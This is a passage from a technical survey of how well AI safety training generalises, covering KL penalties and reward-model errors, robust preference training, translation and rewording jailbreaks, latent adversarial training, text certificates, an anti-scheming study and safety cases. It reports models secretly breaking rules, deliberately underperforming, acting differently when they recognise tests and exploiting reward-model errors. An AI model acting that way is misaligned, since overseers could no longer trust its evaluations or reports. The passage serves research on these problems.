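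Pinsker's inequality limits how often the reward model is wrong, but not how large its errors are. Suppose the share of π₀'s responses that score above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1. The average score is 2, and one response in 100 million scores above 10,000. A tuned model could produce these responses one time in 1,000 and otherwise behave like π₀. Its KL divergence from π₀ would be only 0.011 nats, but its average score would be about 22. If the extreme scores are errors, users gain nothing from the increase.

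Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen whenever scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Some model then has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best model under the objective arbitrarily useful.

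Their tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. They searched directly for text with a very high score. A model that used the best result 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. But they think independence probably fails in practice. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives newer guarantees for training with a KL penalty, but these also assume light-tailed noise.

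The penalty is also an average over the training prompts, so it does not limit how far the model has moved on kinds of prompts that the training set lacks.

### Robust training on preferences

Distributionally robust methods let the prompts or the human preferences change. Most build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of responses. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

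−ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training lowers this loss by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) minimises the worst average loss over all prompt distributions within a chosen total variation distance of the training prompts. It proves that its algorithm converges for log-linear models, which are much simpler than deep networks. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses changes in preferences, and its analysis applies to any procedure that can minimise the robust loss.

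*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows only preferences to change, on the grounds that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts but not about what people want. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and the ambiguity set allows this share to vary by 10 points. The worst case for a model that favours A is 70%, so robust training makes the model less confident in A. But the model still favours A, which is wrong for a population where only 40% prefer A.

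*TPO* (2026) combines three ambiguity sets, one each for the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group and the preferences for each prompt. This covers more shifts, but someone has to choose the size of each set. These methods control a preference loss, and a low loss does not by itself limit how often an agent takes a harmful action.

### Safety training on more varied prompts

Developers can augment safety training data by translating or reformatting harmful requests that the model should refuse. Augmentation requires that these changes leave the correct response the same, and it is still a refusal.

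Early models often failed on forms of request that their training had not covered. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in 2023 that translating harmful requests into languages with little training text got past GPT-4's safety training 79% of the time when an attacker could try several languages, compared with less than 1% in English. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in 2024 that a simple rewording had a similar effect on several leading models. Adding reworded examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's tuning data fixed that weakness, but adding too many made the model refuse more harmless requests.

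Training a model to reason about safety rules can generalise further. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it before answering. When they removed all non-English and encoded prompts from the safety data, the model still handled attacks in those forms about as well as one trained on the full data, probably because it could already read them and so could apply the policy to their content. The experiment tested only two kinds of input absent from safety training and does not bound the failure rate on others.

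Adding examples of good behaviour can make a model behave worse. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on aligned examples raised the rate of misaligned answers in the corresponding test domain for all four models and all three pairs of domains. On the privacy test, Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time after training on privacy examples, compared with 13% after training on safety examples. Testing only on unrelated topics would have missed most of the increase.

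A model's internal representations may help predict how far the effects of tuning extend to other prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that behave badly on many topics after tuning on narrow harmful data. Before tuning, the researchers measured how far each test prompt's representation lay from the average for the tuning data. The greater the distance, the less the tuning tended to affect the response. This is a correlation, and the study concerns harmful tuning. If safety training behaves similarly, developers could use this distance to find prompts that it may not reach, without labelling any responses.

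### Training on perturbed internal representations

Adversarial training usually searches for the worst input with projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes many small changes to an input. Tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, so latent adversarial training changes the network's internal representations, which are lists of numbers. It searches for the worst change to these representations and trains the model to behave well despite it.

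*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses this method to prevent leaks of protected information. PGD runs for eight steps at four layers of the network, searching for a damaging change of Euclidean length at most 2. The training objective then makes a leak less likely under that change. Its other terms reward safe answers without the change, preserve ordinary behaviour on harmless prompts and keep the model close to its starting point in KL divergence.

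Latent adversarial training changes a model's representations during training, in the hope that one change will stand in for many different prompts. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that it improved robustness to attacks absent from training. But to guarantee anything about a set of prompts, developers would have to show that each prompt moves the representations by no more than the permitted amount, and that the search found the worst change within that limit. Nobody has a useful bound on how far ordinary rewordings move the representations, and running PGD does not prove that it has found the worst change.

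Training on altered text can also protect a model against stronger attacks of the same kind. Fu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a simplified transformer can learn to resist an added string of length M by training only on strings of length proportional to √M. Their experiments on open language models showed a matching pattern. But attackers can use other kinds of attack. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, some of them based on adversarial training, with attacks adapted to each. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero failure rates in their original evaluations.

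### What certificates for text cover

Certificates for text mostly apply to classifiers, such as one that labels a prompt as harmful or harmless. These certificates use randomised smoothing, with random changes to words instead of Gaussian noise. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and replaces them with words of similar meaning to certify that changing a few words won't change the label. *AdaptDel* deletes tokens at random and certifies that the label will stay the same under any edits, up to a given number.

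Random deletion works because it can remove the tokens an attacker has changed. Suppose a smoothed classifier deletes each token with probability 0.9 and returns the most common label across many randomly deleted copies of the text. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the probability that all the replacements are deleted, and so have no effect, is 0.9^r. The share of votes for a label can therefore change by at most 1 − 0.9^r. A label with 99% of the vote keeps a majority after six replacements, because 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) is about 0.52, but the calculation does not guarantee a majority after seven. The classifier also has to label each copy from only about a tenth of the original tokens.

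Another approach protects a detector of harmful prompts from text that an attacker adds at the end. The system runs the detector on the full prompt and on 20 shorter versions, with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the detector flags any version. If an attacker adds at most 20 tokens, one of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so a detector that catches 92% of the original prompts also catches at least 92% of the extended ones. The method requires 21 runs of the detector and raises more false alarms, on up to 21% of harmless prompts if each run has a false alarm rate of 1%. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same close link between certified accuracy and the detector's accuracy on the original text.

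Certificates based on edit distance do not cover translations or complete rewordings, which change too many tokens. They can also cover edits that change the meaning. If a classifier of medical reports is certified against even one edit, it must give "no tumour" and "a tumour" the same label.

The amount of computation required is a further limit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a baseline of about 2,000 model runs per input for ordinary smoothing. It proposes substitutes that need less computation and have a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs rather than for each input separately.

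### A test of trained behaviour in unfamiliar situations

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI trained its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments designed to differ from the training tasks.

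Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is strong evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar tasks, but 26 evaluations are too few for a strong guarantee. Even if a model had behaved perfectly in all of them, and they had been a random sample of every kind of situation it might meet, it could still fail in up to 11% of those kinds, at 95% confidence. The evaluations were not a random sample, and further testing found more misbehaviour.

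The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. They acted covertly less often when the researchers increased their awareness of being tested, and more often when the researchers reduced it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of all other situations. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, while its rate in real use would be 4%.

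If a model can tell when it is being tested, adding more test tasks cannot remove the distribution shift between testing and deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites studies that found that both open and proprietary models can recognise tests. It also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Researchers can reduce the effect by altering a model's internal activations, but they are then testing a slightly different model from the one people will use.

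### Safety cases

When developers have no proof that covers every input, they can argue from the evidence they have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as an organised argument for why an AI system is safe in one specific setting, either during training or in use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, lists the main requirements:

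- The document covers alignment training, containment of the model and live monitoring.
- Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

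Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use inside or outside the company.

The proposal is for structured evidence rather than proof. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. The company could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on isolating models, including from the live internet.

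Several layers of protection can strengthen a safety case, but how much depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a model attempts a harmful action in one task in 1,000, and isolation and monitoring would each stop 99% of attempts on their own. If the two fail independently, harm occurs in one task in 10 million. If the monitor misses exactly the attempts that get past isolation, harm occurs in one task in 100,000. A skilled attempt may well defeat both layers, so the safety case should include evidence about combined failures, not only each layer's success rate.

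Some failures may also be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment, as Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. Even 10,000 independent tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures a day for a system that does a million similar tasks daily.

Outside reviewers can check some of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded attempts to subvert safeguards and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.
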